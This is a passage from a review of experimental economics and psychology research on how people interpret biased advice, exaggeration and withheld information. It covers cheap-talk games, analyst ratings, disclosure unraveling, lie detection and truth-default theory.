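In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated the experiment with 118 students in Taiwan and added a simpler version with three numbers instead of five. They classed 12–14% of senders as truthful in both versions. In the simpler version, the share at level 1 was 25% rather than 39%, and more senders reached level 2. People evidently think further ahead when the game is easier, so a sender's level isn't a fixed trait.

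After most messages, the Taiwanese receivers tended to choose the best or second-best action. When they heard the highest claim, 5, they chose 3.4 on average, while the best single reply to what senders actually did was 4, so if anything they trusted this claim too little. Receivers therefore do not always over-trust as they did in Los Angeles, even in games of nearly the same design.

### Why senders tell the truth

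Senders may tell the truth because they dislike lying, or because they haven't worked out how to profit from it. The difference matters to a receiver, because a sender who hasn't worked out how to profit from lying may do so later. In Cai and Wang's game, with a bias of 4, a sender who always told the truth would have earned 23 points a round, against 46 for one who added the bias.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment in Hong Kong to separate the two explanations. A sender saw a colour, blue or green, and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver could then guess blue, guess green or play safe. Playing safe earned both players 50. A correct guess earned the receiver 80, and a wrong guess earned the receiver 10.

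When the colour was blue, the sender also wanted the receiver to guess correctly. When it was green, he earned 50 if she played safe, 30 if she guessed blue and 10 if she guessed green. In equilibrium his messages reveal nothing and she always plays safe.

To find out what participants were thinking, the researchers put them in teams of two. Each person said what they expected the other side to do and wrote an argument for their preferred choice. The computer then randomly selected one teammate's choice to carry out, so both had a reason to argue sincerely.

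About 95% of the senders' explanations mentioned payoffs, and only 6% expressed any wish to be truthful for its own sake. Of the messages they sent, 85% were the most profitable available, given what the senders expected receivers to do. That share was 70% when the colour was green and the truth could hurt the senders.

Concern for the receiver didn't explain much either. Senders knew whether a round would count towards the receiver's pay, and they were not significantly more truthful when it did. The participants also reported dice rolls to the experimenter and earned more for reporting higher rolls. Researchers often use such tasks to measure how much people dislike lying, but people who were honest about the dice were not reliably more honest in the colour game.

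Limited reasoning therefore explains most, though not quite all, of the overcommunication in this game. When the colour was green, 53% of messages were "either", which is vague but true. Lafky and colleagues found some signs that the people who chose it were avoiding an outright lie.

Receivers averaged 57.6 points, more than the 50 they would have earned in equilibrium. The message "blue" was true 75% of the time, so guessing blue after hearing it earned an average of 62.5 points (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10). The 62% of receivers who guessed blue after hearing the message were right to trust it.

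Receivers handled "either" much less well. The colour was green in 92% of these cases, so guessing green would have earned about 74 points. Yet about half of receivers took this true but evasive statement literally and played safe, as if the sender had told them nothing, giving up about 24 points.

### When it pays to believe an exaggeration

A receiver can even do better by believing an exaggerated claim than she would in the equilibrium of the basic model. Suppose again that x lies between 0 and 1 and b is 0.12. If the sender reports x + 0.12 and the receiver believes him, she is always 0.12 too high and loses 0.12², or 0.0144, compared with 0.035 in the two-interval equilibrium. All of her error is now systematic, but she loses less than she would from the imprecision of vague messages. The sender also does better, because he gets exactly the action he wants.

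This holds for any bias small enough to allow informative talk. With N intervals, the receiver's equilibrium loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least b², the total loss from believing x + b. When talk conveys nothing, she loses 1/12, so believing x + b is still better if b is below about 0.29.

Cai and Wang's payoffs show the same pattern. If senders with a bias of 2 had added 2 to every number, up to the top of the scale, a receiver who believed them would have earned about 89 points, compared with 87 in equilibrium. If senders with a bias of 4 had added 4 in the same way, a receiver who believed them would have earned 63, compared with 72 for ignoring them.

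Such trust is safe only if the sender reports no more than x + b. He will stop there only if he expects receivers to believe him and wants no action higher than x + b. If he thinks the receiver will subtract 0.12, he reports x + 0.24, and a receiver who believes this loses 0.058, more than in equilibrium. If he reports x + 0.36, she loses 0.13 and would do better to ignore him. A seller who wants the highest possible price has no point at which he would prefer to stop exaggerating.

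The receiver also has a reason to start subtracting the 0.12, and the sender will exaggerate more if he notices. Trust can therefore last when senders are slow to adapt or are penalized for larger lies. For example, the level-1 senders in Cai and Wang's experiment showed no sign of becoming more strategic over 31 rounds. Receivers would have less reason to trust a sender who can test many messages and see how people respond.

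### Richer language and longer relationships

Most of these games allow only a few fixed messages, while natural language gives real advisers many more ways to be evasive without lying. Even a slightly larger vocabulary changes what senders say. In one of Cai and Wang's extra sessions, senders could send a vague message such as "7 or 9", and they did so in 157 of 496 rounds. Receivers earned a little more than equilibrium predicts when the bias was 1.2 or 2, but the session also had milder penalties, so the vocabulary may not be the reason. In the colour game, senders with something to hide most often chose a vague message.

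None of these experiments let the receiver ask a question. A car buyer can ask whether the car has been in an accident, and the seller must then tell the truth, lie or visibly avoid answering. A conversation could expose an evasive seller, but it could also let him learn what the buyer believes and adjust his story. The fixed-message games can't show which effect is stronger.

Wang and colleagues tested longer relationships in a version of the experiment where the same two people played together throughout. With a bias of 2, the correlation between true numbers and messages was about 0.5, and about a third of senders were truthful. The researchers attribute the difference to repeated contact, since a sender whose partner learns the truth after each round has some reason to protect his credibility.

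### How investors respond to biased analysts

Stock analysts rate companies on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". They have an incentive to rate generously, because "buy" ratings bring in more trading commissions and please the companies they cover. The incentive is stronger for affiliated analysts, whose employers also earn fees by helping those companies sell new shares. Wang and colleagues give the example of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who never gave an internet stock either of the two lowest ratings between 1999 and 2001. He privately disparaged one company while keeping its public rating favourable. Regulators later banned him from the industry for life.

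Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, studied 121,130 ratings of companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. Fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale where 3 means "hold" and 4 means "buy", unaffiliated analysts gave an average rating of 3.76, and affiliated analysts rated companies about a quarter of a point higher.

A rational investor should read such ratings as roughly one step worse than they sound. To see which investors made this adjustment, the researchers treated trades below $20,000 as coming from small investors, mostly individuals, and trades above $50,000 as coming from large ones, mostly institutions. They then measured whether buyers or sellers were pushing harder than usual to trade after each rating.

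| Rating | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought if the analyst was unaffiliated | Bought |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |

Large investors corrected analysts' ratings for bias almost exactly as theory recommends. Small investors took the ratings literally and responded to affiliated and unaffiliated analysts in the same way. Portfolios that followed the ratings literally did worse than the market over every period the researchers examined, and those based on affiliated analysts' ratings did worst.

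Small investors may find it too much trouble to check which analysts are affiliated. That could explain why they treated all analysts alike, but not why they failed to discount ratings in general. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also looked at firms that never helped companies issue shares or bonds, whose independence is easier to spot. These firms gave the least inflated ratings, yet small investors showed no unusual response to them.

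The researchers also doubt that inattention is to blame, though their argument for this is less convincing. They reason that small investors noticed the ratings, since they traded on them, and so should have noticed how rare "sell" ratings were. But someone who reads a single "buy" rating doesn't see the thousands of others, and Enke's experiment suggests that people often fail to think about what they haven't seen.

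The analysts may also have believed what they wrote. They can often choose which companies to cover, and they may choose the ones they like. Investors should discount the ratings in that case too, but the error would come from sincere optimism, not from a wish to mislead. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing analysts' ratings with the earnings forecasts they issued at the same time. They found that small investors followed the ratings but not the forecasts. An analyst who wanted to influence small investors would therefore gain more by inflating the rating than the forecast.

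Trades are only indirect evidence of what people believe. A "buy" rating might prompt a purchase just by drawing an investor's attention to a company, and the size of a trade is an imperfect guide to who made it. Even so, another study, described in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Analyze this* (2006), supports the same conclusion. It covered more than 50,000 reports by 2,794 analysts from 1993 to 1999. Small and large investors both reacted to the reports, but the large ones made more money from doing so.

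Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest several reasons for the gap between institutions and individuals. Institutions employ specialists who make investment decisions every day and get frequent feedback, and institutions that invest badly lose clients. An individual who invests occasionally has little chance to learn how reliable a "buy" rating is.

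## What silence should reveal and what people infer from it

A biased source can mislead people by withholding information instead of exaggerating. A car seller with a bad inspection report can keep it to himself, and if the buyer doesn't wonder why she hasn't seen one, he may do as well as if he had lied. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Truth-in-advertising laws put many firms in roughly that position.

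Models predict that a rational buyer learns nothing from the cheap talk of a seller who wants the highest possible price, but learns everything if the seller cannot lie and can only show the report or withhold it.

### How silence unravels

Suppose x is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely. The sender sees x and either shows it to the receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses x. She wants her guess to be as close to x as possible, while the sender wants her guess to be as high as possible.

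If every sender stayed silent, the receiver would learn nothing from silence and would guess the average, 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by showing their numbers. Once they do, the silent senders have a 1, 2 or 3, so the receiver lowers her guess to 2, and senders with a 3 gain by disclosing. Only senders with a 1 or a 2 are then silent, so the receiver guesses 1.5, and senders with a 2 disclose too. This leaves only senders with a 1, so the receiver guesses 1 when she sees no number.

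Jin and colleagues credit this result, which economists call unraveling, to papers by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom from 1978 to 1981. At each step, the receiver's guess is the average of the numbers that senders are still withholding, not a punishment for keeping quiet. By the end she makes no errors, whereas a rational receiver of cheap talk is right only on average.

The argument needs several assumptions:

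- The sender can't fake or alter the evidence.
- The receiver knows that he has it.
- Showing it costs him nothing.
- He always gains from a higher guess, and the receiver knows this.
- The receiver draws the right inference from silence, and the sender expects her to.

Disclosure can break down even if the receiver reasons perfectly. Suppose that showing a number is as bad for the sender as lowering the receiver's guess by 1.2 points. A sender with a 2 would then get 0.8 by showing it, but 1 by staying silent even if the receiver assumed he had a 1, so he doesn't show it. If senders with higher numbers still disclose, the receiver guesses 1.5 after silence, the average of 1 and 2.

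Silence also persists if some senders have no evidence to show. Suppose that 20 of 100 senders have none and the other 80 have evidence, 16 for each number. The true numbers of the 20 average 3. If the senders with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, there are 52 silent senders and their numbers average about 2.1. A sender with a 2 is then slightly better off silent, and one with a 3 is better off disclosing, so nobody has a reason to change. Firms can exploit this by choosing not to test their products, which leaves them with nothing to withhold.

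Some senders don't want the highest guess. An employee might prefer to look average if his boss dismisses weak workers and gives strong ones extra work. If all such employees stay silent, the boss guesses 3, which is what each of them wants, so none has a reason to disclose.

In all these examples, the rational receiver's guess after silence equals the average number among all the silent senders, including any who have no evidence. Her guesses are imprecise but not systematically wrong. So the fact that many firms in a market keep quiet about quality doesn't prove that their customers are credulous.

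### When the receiver partly neglects what silence means

The last assumption on the list concerns the receiver's reasoning, and Eyster and Rabin relax it in their model of neglect. If the receiver puts weight χ on the belief that silence carries no information, then:

guess after silence = (1 − χ) × average withheld number + χ × 3

If senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the average withheld number is 1.5 and the receiver guesses 1.5 + 1.5χ. A sender with a 2 gains from silence if that guess is above 2, which happens when χ exceeds 1/3. The receiver then overestimates the withheld number by 1.5χ on average. A sender with a 3 still discloses, because the receiver's guess after silence can't exceed 3.

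Full disclosure can also remain an equilibrium with a fair amount of neglect, up to χ = 1/2. If only senders with a 1 stay silent, the receiver guesses 1 + 2χ. A sender with a 2 gains nothing by staying silent as long as that guess is at most 2, which holds up to χ = 1/2. When χ is between 1/3 and 1/2, both outcomes are possible.

| χ | Guess if only 1s are silent | Guess if 1s and 2s are silent | Can a 2 stay hidden? |
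|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | No |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | Either outcome is stable |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | Yes |

The outcome can depend on whether senders start out silent or disclosing. If everyone is silent at first and χ is 0.4, senders with high numbers disclose as before, but the process stops when the receiver's guess about a silent sender falls to 2.1, because a sender with a 2 then does better by staying silent. If disclosure is already the custom, the guess is 1.8 and a sender with a 2 keeps disclosing. The receiver is more accurate in this case, with a mean squared error across all five numbers of about 0.13, compared with 0.24 when senders also hide the 2s. A temporary rule that forced everyone to disclose could therefore have a lasting effect in this model.

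When senders with a 2 stay silent, credulity hurts the receiver in two ways. She overestimates the silent senders, and this leads some of them to stay silent. By contrast, the observer of a manipulated sales record doesn't cause the manager to manipulate more, however credulous she is.

The threshold of 1/3 exists only because the numbers come in whole steps. Eyster and Rabin's example is a politician who may have done something unseemly and prefers voters to think it happened long ago. He won't lie about when it happened, but he can refuse to answer. The date can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, so some politicians stay silent as soon as χ is above zero. The share who do is χ/(1 + χ), or a third when χ is 0.5. Eyster and Rabin allow politicians to lie but make the penalty large enough to deter them, because they had not defined their equilibrium for games in which some senders can't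 send some messages. The five-number version here applies their formula to silence and assumes that the receiver believes any number the sender shows her.

### How people interpret silence in the laboratory

Jin and colleagues ran the five-number game with 324 people at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, the computer matched people into anonymous pairs and showed the sender a number. He could click "report" or "skip". If he skipped, the message area on the receiver's screen stayed blank, and she knew he had chosen to skip. She then guessed the number to the nearest half. She earned 110 points for a perfect guess, 90 if she was off by 1, and about 57 if she was off by 2.

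Some participants kept the same role throughout, and others switched roles at random. One group of those who switched also received feedback after every round, including the true number and their own payoff.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders disclosing a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders disclosing a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
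| Senders disclosing a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders disclosing a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders disclosing a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average withheld number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unraveling was mostly complete. Nearly all senders with a 4 or a 5 disclosed it, and most with a 3 did too, but senders with a 2 disclosed it only 44.5% of the time across the three groups. Without feedback, a sender with a 2 was right to keep quiet, since receivers guessed more than 2 on average when the sender disclosed nothing.

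Receivers treated silence as bad news but did not lower their guesses enough. A receiver who read nothing into silence would have guessed 3. In the group with fixed roles, the withheld numbers averaged 1.73, so receivers should have lowered their guesses by 1.27. Their guesses were still about 0.51 too high, which left 40% of the needed correction unmade. This share was also 40% among role-switchers without feedback, but 16% among role-switchers with feedback. In Eyster and Rabin's formula, these shares are the values of χ. A value of 0.40 is high enough to keep 2s hidden, but 0.16 is not.

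When senders stayed silent, receivers earned 10–13% less than they would have with the best possible guess. Low stakes don't seem to explain this. Jin and colleagues had 57 people play once more for ten times the money, and receivers' losses hardly changed.

The error also appeared in other versions of the game. With ten numbers instead of five, receivers guessed 3.4 after silence when the average withheld number was 2.6. Among 212 people at New York University, the average overestimate was 0.45, close to the 0.48 in the matching group at Harvard.

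Some of the overestimate might come from confusion, or from kindness towards senders with low numbers. Receivers who could see that the number was 1 still guessed between 1.25 and 1.53 on average, which can't be an inference problem. Jin and colleagues used these rounds to estimate how much confusion and kindness there was, and found that the same amounts couldn't explain the guesses after silence. The model fitted far better once it allowed for naivety. In a small follow-up, they had 26 people guess again in a version where no sender's pay was at stake. The guesses didn't fall, which also counts against kindness as the explanation.

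The average χ was 0.40, but most receivers were close to one extreme or the other. The individual estimates are rough because receivers guessed in steps of a half, and each guess is consistent with a range of beliefs.

### Why receivers find the problem harder than senders

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked people what they thought the other side had done. Senders without feedback believed that receivers guessed 2.27 or 2.14 on average after silence, depending on the group. The actual averages were 2.24 and 2.28. More than 85% of senders' choices were consistent with their own beliefs. Receivers' beliefs were less accurate. In the two groups without feedback, they thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 had disclosed it, but about 42% had. They also underestimated how many senders disclosed a 3, so they overestimated how often silent senders had a 2 or 3.

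Many of these people had played both roles, so a person who hid a 2 as a sender could, a few rounds later, fail to suspect another sender of hiding one.

Senders and receivers have to reason differently. A sender who knows his number is 2 only has to estimate the typical guess after silence and check whether it is above 2. The receiver has to imagine senders with each of the five numbers, estimate how many of them would stay silent, and average the silent senders' numbers. With 100 senders for each number and the disclosure rates in the fixed-role group, about 89 of the 1s, 58 of the 2s, 18 of the 3s, 5 of the 4s and 3 of the 5s would be silent, giving an average of about 1.7. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it requires thinking through hypothetical cases, a difficulty other researchers have found in voting experiments.

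A blank screen may also do little to prompt receivers to ask why information is missing, whereas a "buy" rating or a seller's claim at least gives them something to be suspicious of. Enke's participants made much the same mistake with no sender involved, averaging the numbers they could see and forgetting the rest.

The contrast between the roles was smaller, however, when the sender's choice required thought. Senders lost only about 5–7% of their best possible earnings on average, but that average includes all the rounds in which they had a 4 or a 5 and the right choice was obvious. When they had a 1 or a 2, they lost between 9% and 13%, about as much as receivers lost after silence. Senders had accurate beliefs on average, but many of them still chose badly in those rounds.

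### What feedback teaches

Receivers improved a great deal when they learned the true number after every round. They overestimated withheld numbers by 0.30 in the first 15 rounds and by only 0.03 in the last 15. Without feedback, the overestimate fell from 0.58 to 0.42 among people who switched roles, and those who were always receivers didn't improve.

Feedback changed receivers' guesses more than their understanding. After 45 rounds of feedback, they still thought that only 32% of senders had disclosed a 2, when 50% had. They seem to have learned to guess low after a blank screen without learning why. Such a lesson may not carry over to a new setting. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which people had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of numbers to another.

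Statistics about senders didn't help receivers the way this experience did. At the end of some sessions, Jin and colleagues showed everyone a table of how often senders had disclosed and withheld each number, then ran five more rounds. Guesses after silence didn't fall, and if anything they rose slightly. In an early summary on VoxEU, an economic policy website, the researchers had recommended publishing such figures as a realistic way to educate consumers. The larger data set doesn't support that advice and fits better with Knapp and Stelzeneder's finding that telling receivers the lying rate helped them little.

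### Markets where buyers learned to assume the worst

Unraveling went further in an older experiment on auctions. Film distributors often sold cinemas the right to show a film before anyone had seen it, a practice called blind bidding. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, recreated it in the laboratory. Each of four sellers had an object worth between 1 and 125 cents and could reveal its value truthfully or conceal it before four buyers bid. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that a model in which buyers "assume the worst" predicted behaviour well, although the market took time to reach the predicted outcome.

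Eyster and Rabin reanalyzed the same data and found neglect. Across all rounds, sellers concealed 35% of the objects. The concealed objects were worth 31 cents on average, but the winning bids for them averaged 39 cents. Among people who had already played at least ten rounds, sellers concealed 27% of the objects, which were worth 23 cents on average and drew an average winning bid of 27 cents.

A buyer who ignored the concealment would have valued each object at 63 cents, the average of all the possible values. Relative to that value, the winning bids were missing 25% of the necessary discount overall and 10% among experienced players. Eyster and Rabin estimate higher values of χ, at 0.44 and 0.27 respectively. They assume that buyers expected every low-value seller to conceal and every high-value seller to reveal, but some sellers in the early rounds concealed valuable objects by mistake.

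Both readings of the data are reasonable, since buyers overpaid but did so by less as they gained experience. But the winning bid is a poor guide to the average buyer, because the most optimistic bidder wins. In one of the three groups, a single person won 16 of the 20 late auctions for concealed objects. Sellers can therefore keep profiting from silence even if only one bidder in four misreads it.

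### Senders who plan their silence

In the games so far, the sender decides what to show after seeing the evidence. A firm may instead adopt a policy beforehand, such as an accounting standard that determines which results it will publish. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) studied with 384 students in New York how such commitment changes what information reaches the receiver.

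The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender chose a plan for which message to send, and the receiver could see this plan. After the draw, the sender could secretly revise it. The message came from the original plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session. In some sessions the sender could say anything, and in others the sender could only tell the truth or stay silent.

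If the plan rarely binds, the game with verifiable messages is close to the one that Jin and colleagues studied, and the receiver should learn the ball's color. A sender with a red ball shows it, so silence means blue. If the plan always binds, the sender can plan never to show a red ball and to show a blue one half the time. Two-thirds of the balls then go unannounced, half of these are red, and a rational receiver might as well guess red. Silence is just favorable enough to support the guess the sender wants, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor designed a test that was just incriminating enough.

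Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make from the sender's messages.

| Chance that the plan binds | Truth or silence: predicted / observed | Free to lie: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0 / 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.34 |

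When senders' plans were rarely binding, senders who couldn't lie revealed somewhat too little, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Receivers then failed to use some of the available information. In preliminary results that Fréchette and colleagues presented in 2017, receivers' actual guesses had a correlation of only 0.80 with the ball. When plans were binding, the same rule against lying led senders to reveal far more than they should have. Many disclosed good news out of habit and missed the chance to use silence to their advantage. The researchers call this commitment blindness.

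When senders can only tell the truth or stay silent, people learn too little from them if the senders choose after seeing the evidence, but not in every case. Banning lies also helped more than the theory predicts. With fully binding plans, the ban should have made no difference, but it more than doubled the correlation.

When plans were fully binding, these receivers responded to the probability implied by a silent sender's plan about as well as they responded to the same probability when another sender said "red". In every round, they could see the plan of the sender they faced. Jin and colleagues' receivers had to work out the senders' behaviour for themselves, and got one table of averages after 45 rounds. This difference suggests that receivers have more trouble imagining what a sender would have done than interpreting silence itself.

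### Evasion compared with lying

Outside the laboratory, a sender who wants to hide something can often either stay silent or lie. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, compared the options in three experiments with 3,615 people. In their example, a manager knows that the board has already turned down an employee's promotion. The manager could claim that the board is considering it favourably, pretend not to know, change the subject, or say truthfully that promotions are on the agenda for the next meeting.

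In the experiments, senders earned more if the receiver chose red. When they knew that the true colour was blue, they had to choose between telling the truth and using one form of deception, which differed between groups. Senders were more willing to deceive by silence or a partial truth than by a direct lie. They thought a lie was, if anything, more likely to get the response they wanted, but they gave up some of that advantage to avoid telling one.

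As predicted, receivers followed direct lies most often. Partial truths were the next most persuasive, ahead of silence and pretended ignorance. Receivers in every group thought senders were equally likely to deceive them, so suspicion can't explain the differences. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that receivers took messages at face value and acted on whatever recommendation the words contained, and a blank message contains none.

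A tactic's total harm depends on how often senders use it as well as how well it works. Silence fools a smaller share of receivers than lies do, but more senders are willing to use it, and Alempaki and colleagues calculate that evasion can do more harm than direct lies. Senders favor silence partly because they can deny that they meant to mislead. When they knew that the receiver would later find out what they had done, they no longer used silence significantly more than lies, although they still preferred partial truths.

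Silence was harder to interpret here than in the five-number game, because a silent sender might not have known the colour. A receiver who allowed for that possibility wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

### Films, restaurants and other withheld evidence

Firms withhold a lot of information they could easily provide. Jin and colleagues list restaurants that didn't post their hygiene grades until the law required it, universities that publicised only the rankings in which they did well, and foods that carried no nutritional information before it became mandatory.

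By the logic of unraveling, a restaurant with a B should post it, because customers would otherwise suspect a C. Many didn't, which is consistent with customers being credulous but has other possible explanations. Diners may not know that grades exist, or may not care much about the difference between an A and a B. A restaurant might also expect that posting a B would make people think about hygiene when they otherwise wouldn't. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know what customers believed about the restaurants that didn't post a grade.

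Evidence from the cinema comes closer to this. Distributors usually let critics see a film before it opens, but sometimes they hold it back until the release. Jin and colleagues describe a study of these "cold openings" by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, who found that distributors tend to withhold their worse films and that audiences don't fully infer the lower quality. This fits the laboratory evidence, where receivers also drew only part of the inference. The film evidence is less conclusive than an experiment because distributors choose which films to hold back, and they may pick those whose audiences take little notice of critics.

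The laboratory results on feedback suggest that such errors will last where people rarely find out what was withheld. Someone who buys a cereal every week soon finds out whether it is crunchy, and can learn what it usually means when the box doesn't say. A diner rarely discovers how clean the kitchen was, and a person who buys a car every ten years has few chances to learn. For products like restaurant meals and cars, Jin and colleagues think that mandatory disclosure may be necessary to get all the information disclosed. They add that it may not be enough, because there is growing evidence that people don't always make good use of the information firms are required to disclose.

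## Lie detection and advice-taking: are people credulous in general?

Some investors take "buy" ratings literally, and some diners overlook a missing hygiene grade. Both may be examples of a general tendency to believe other people too readily. Psychologists have studied this tendency for decades, but their results seem to conflict. Research on lie detection suggests that people are too trusting, while research on advice suggests that they listen to others too little.

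### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 papers and other documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, participants watched or heard strangers make statements, half of them lies, and immediately called each one true or false. They had no training and no way to check the facts.

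People judging whether statements were true or lies were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they called about 57% of all statements true.

This tendency to believe explains very little of their poor performance. Bond and DePaulo separately estimated how well participants could tell lies from truths. Without the tendency, participants with the same ability would still have been right only about 55% of the time. The main problem was that strangers gave few signs of whether they were lying. Participants did worse with silent video than with written transcripts, so a speaker's words were evidently more useful than their face and hands.

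### Truth as the default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks these experiments understate how trusting people are, because the experimenters ask participants to look for lies. According to his truth-default theory, people in ordinary conversation don't consider that a speaker might be lying unless something prompts them to. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) describes experiments in which research assistants pose as fellow participants. The real participants almost never suspect the assistants, so they detect close to none of these lies, rather than 47%.

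Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival explanation, the Adaptive Lie Detector theory. According to this theory, people use reliable clues when they have them. Otherwise they guess that the speaker is honest, because most speakers are.

Both theories predict that people tend to believe what they are told, but they differ on what happens when lies become more common. Someone who makes educated guesses reasons much like a rational receiver and should grow more suspicious as she learns of the change, whereas someone who believes by default won't consider how common lies are until something makes her suspicious.

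Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of honest statements in three experiments with 568 people. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with that share, as it would if people judged statements the same way regardless of how many were honest. If participants had known the share, they could also have done well when most statements were lies, by disbelieving nearly everything. The result counts against the educated-guess theory only if participants had a fair chance to notice how many statements were lies.

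In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025), 265 people in the UK said they would expect, on average, 37% of others to lie to them in any given interaction. Few people treat everyday conversation with that much suspicion, which fits Levine's view that they rarely think about lying until someone raises it. Across three studies with 679 people, those with more trusting personalities were no more likely to judge doubtful statements true.

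### When it makes sense to believe everything

Levine doesn't regard the truth default as a flaw, because most communication is honest. UAB News (2021) describes a study of his in which more than 630 people recorded their lies every day for three months. About three-quarters told two or fewer a day, while 6% averaged more than six.

Suppose that 95% of statements are honest. Out of 1,000 statements, 950 are then true and 50 are lies. Someone who believes them all makes 50 mistakes. Someone who judges each one as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants did would catch about 24 of the lies, but would also reject about 370 true statements. She would be right only 60% of the time. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives the general formula, which he developed with Hee Sun Park:

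accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

| Honest statements | Accuracy if she believes everything | Accuracy if she judges each statement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |

Believing everything is the more accurate policy as long as more than about 55% of statements are honest.

Bayes' rule supports the same policy. When 95% of statements are honest, a hunch that someone is lying raises the chance of a lie only from 5% to 6%. A rational receiver would usually still believe the speaker, so trusting people in everyday conversation is not a sign of poor reasoning. The receiver should act on such a weak hunch only if believing a lie would be more than about 16 times as bad for her as rejecting a truth.

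The policy fails when lies become more common. The average rate of lying across all conversation is a poor guide to how far to trust a used-car seller about a car, or one of the few prolific liars about anything. The receiver needs to know how often this kind of speaker lies about this kind of subject.

Believing everything can also fail when lies are rare overall, because liars choose what to lie about. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, and that 40 of those lies are among the 100 statements that bear on an important decision. Someone who believes everything is right about 95% of all the statements, but only 60% of those that bear on the decision. She may even feel reassured because the speakers are generally honest.

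Counting lies also misses the harm a source can do by selecting true facts that give readers a distorted view. An experiment in *Falsehoods offer no persuasive advantage over selective facts* used language models to write articles based on selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. Lies changed readers' opinions a lot, but no more than selected true facts did.

### The case that people are hard to fool

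The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are not gullible. If listeners believed whatever they heard, he reasons, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. He concludes that people must have evolved ways to screen what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe and consider the arguments for it. They also ask whether the speaker is likely to know, cares about their interests and can be held accountable. Mercier writes in *Not Born Yesterday* that "by default we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas", a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of the book.

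Mercier's main evidence is that mass persuasion usually fails. Flyers and automated calls have almost no net effect on US presidential elections, and Nazi propaganda barely changed Germans' views. He thinks people reject useful messages, such as evidence that vaccines work, more often than they accept false ones. When false ideas do spread, it is often because they seem intuitively right, and many people who profess outlandish beliefs don't act on them.

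Research on news gives him some support. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news stories. Participants rated true stories as much more accurate than false ones, and their mistakes leaned slightly towards doubting true stories. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) tested true and false messages on 4,607 people. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) reports that the true messages were more persuasive.

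However, fact-checkers had already singled out most of the false stories in Pfänder and Altay's data, and such stories may be unusually easy to spot. Three papers used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. Their participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and they more often believed false headlines than doubted true ones. Nearly all these experiments also asked people to think about accuracy, which they may not do when scrolling through the news.

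The failure of mass persuasion is weaker evidence against credulity than it looks. A campaign flyer may change no votes because nobody reads it or because most voters have already decided, and neither would show that people see through biased claims. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict agrees that people resist new ideas, but thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation can work.

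Senders who know what an audience believes can also exploit the audience's habit of checking claims against those beliefs, by choosing claims that fit. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, which combines 31 studies, reports that people lean towards judging news true when it seems familiar or fits their politics.

### How much weight people give to advice

In a typical advice experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees someone else's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice measures how far she moves:

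weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If she first says 400 miles, hears 500 and settles on 437, the weight is 37%.

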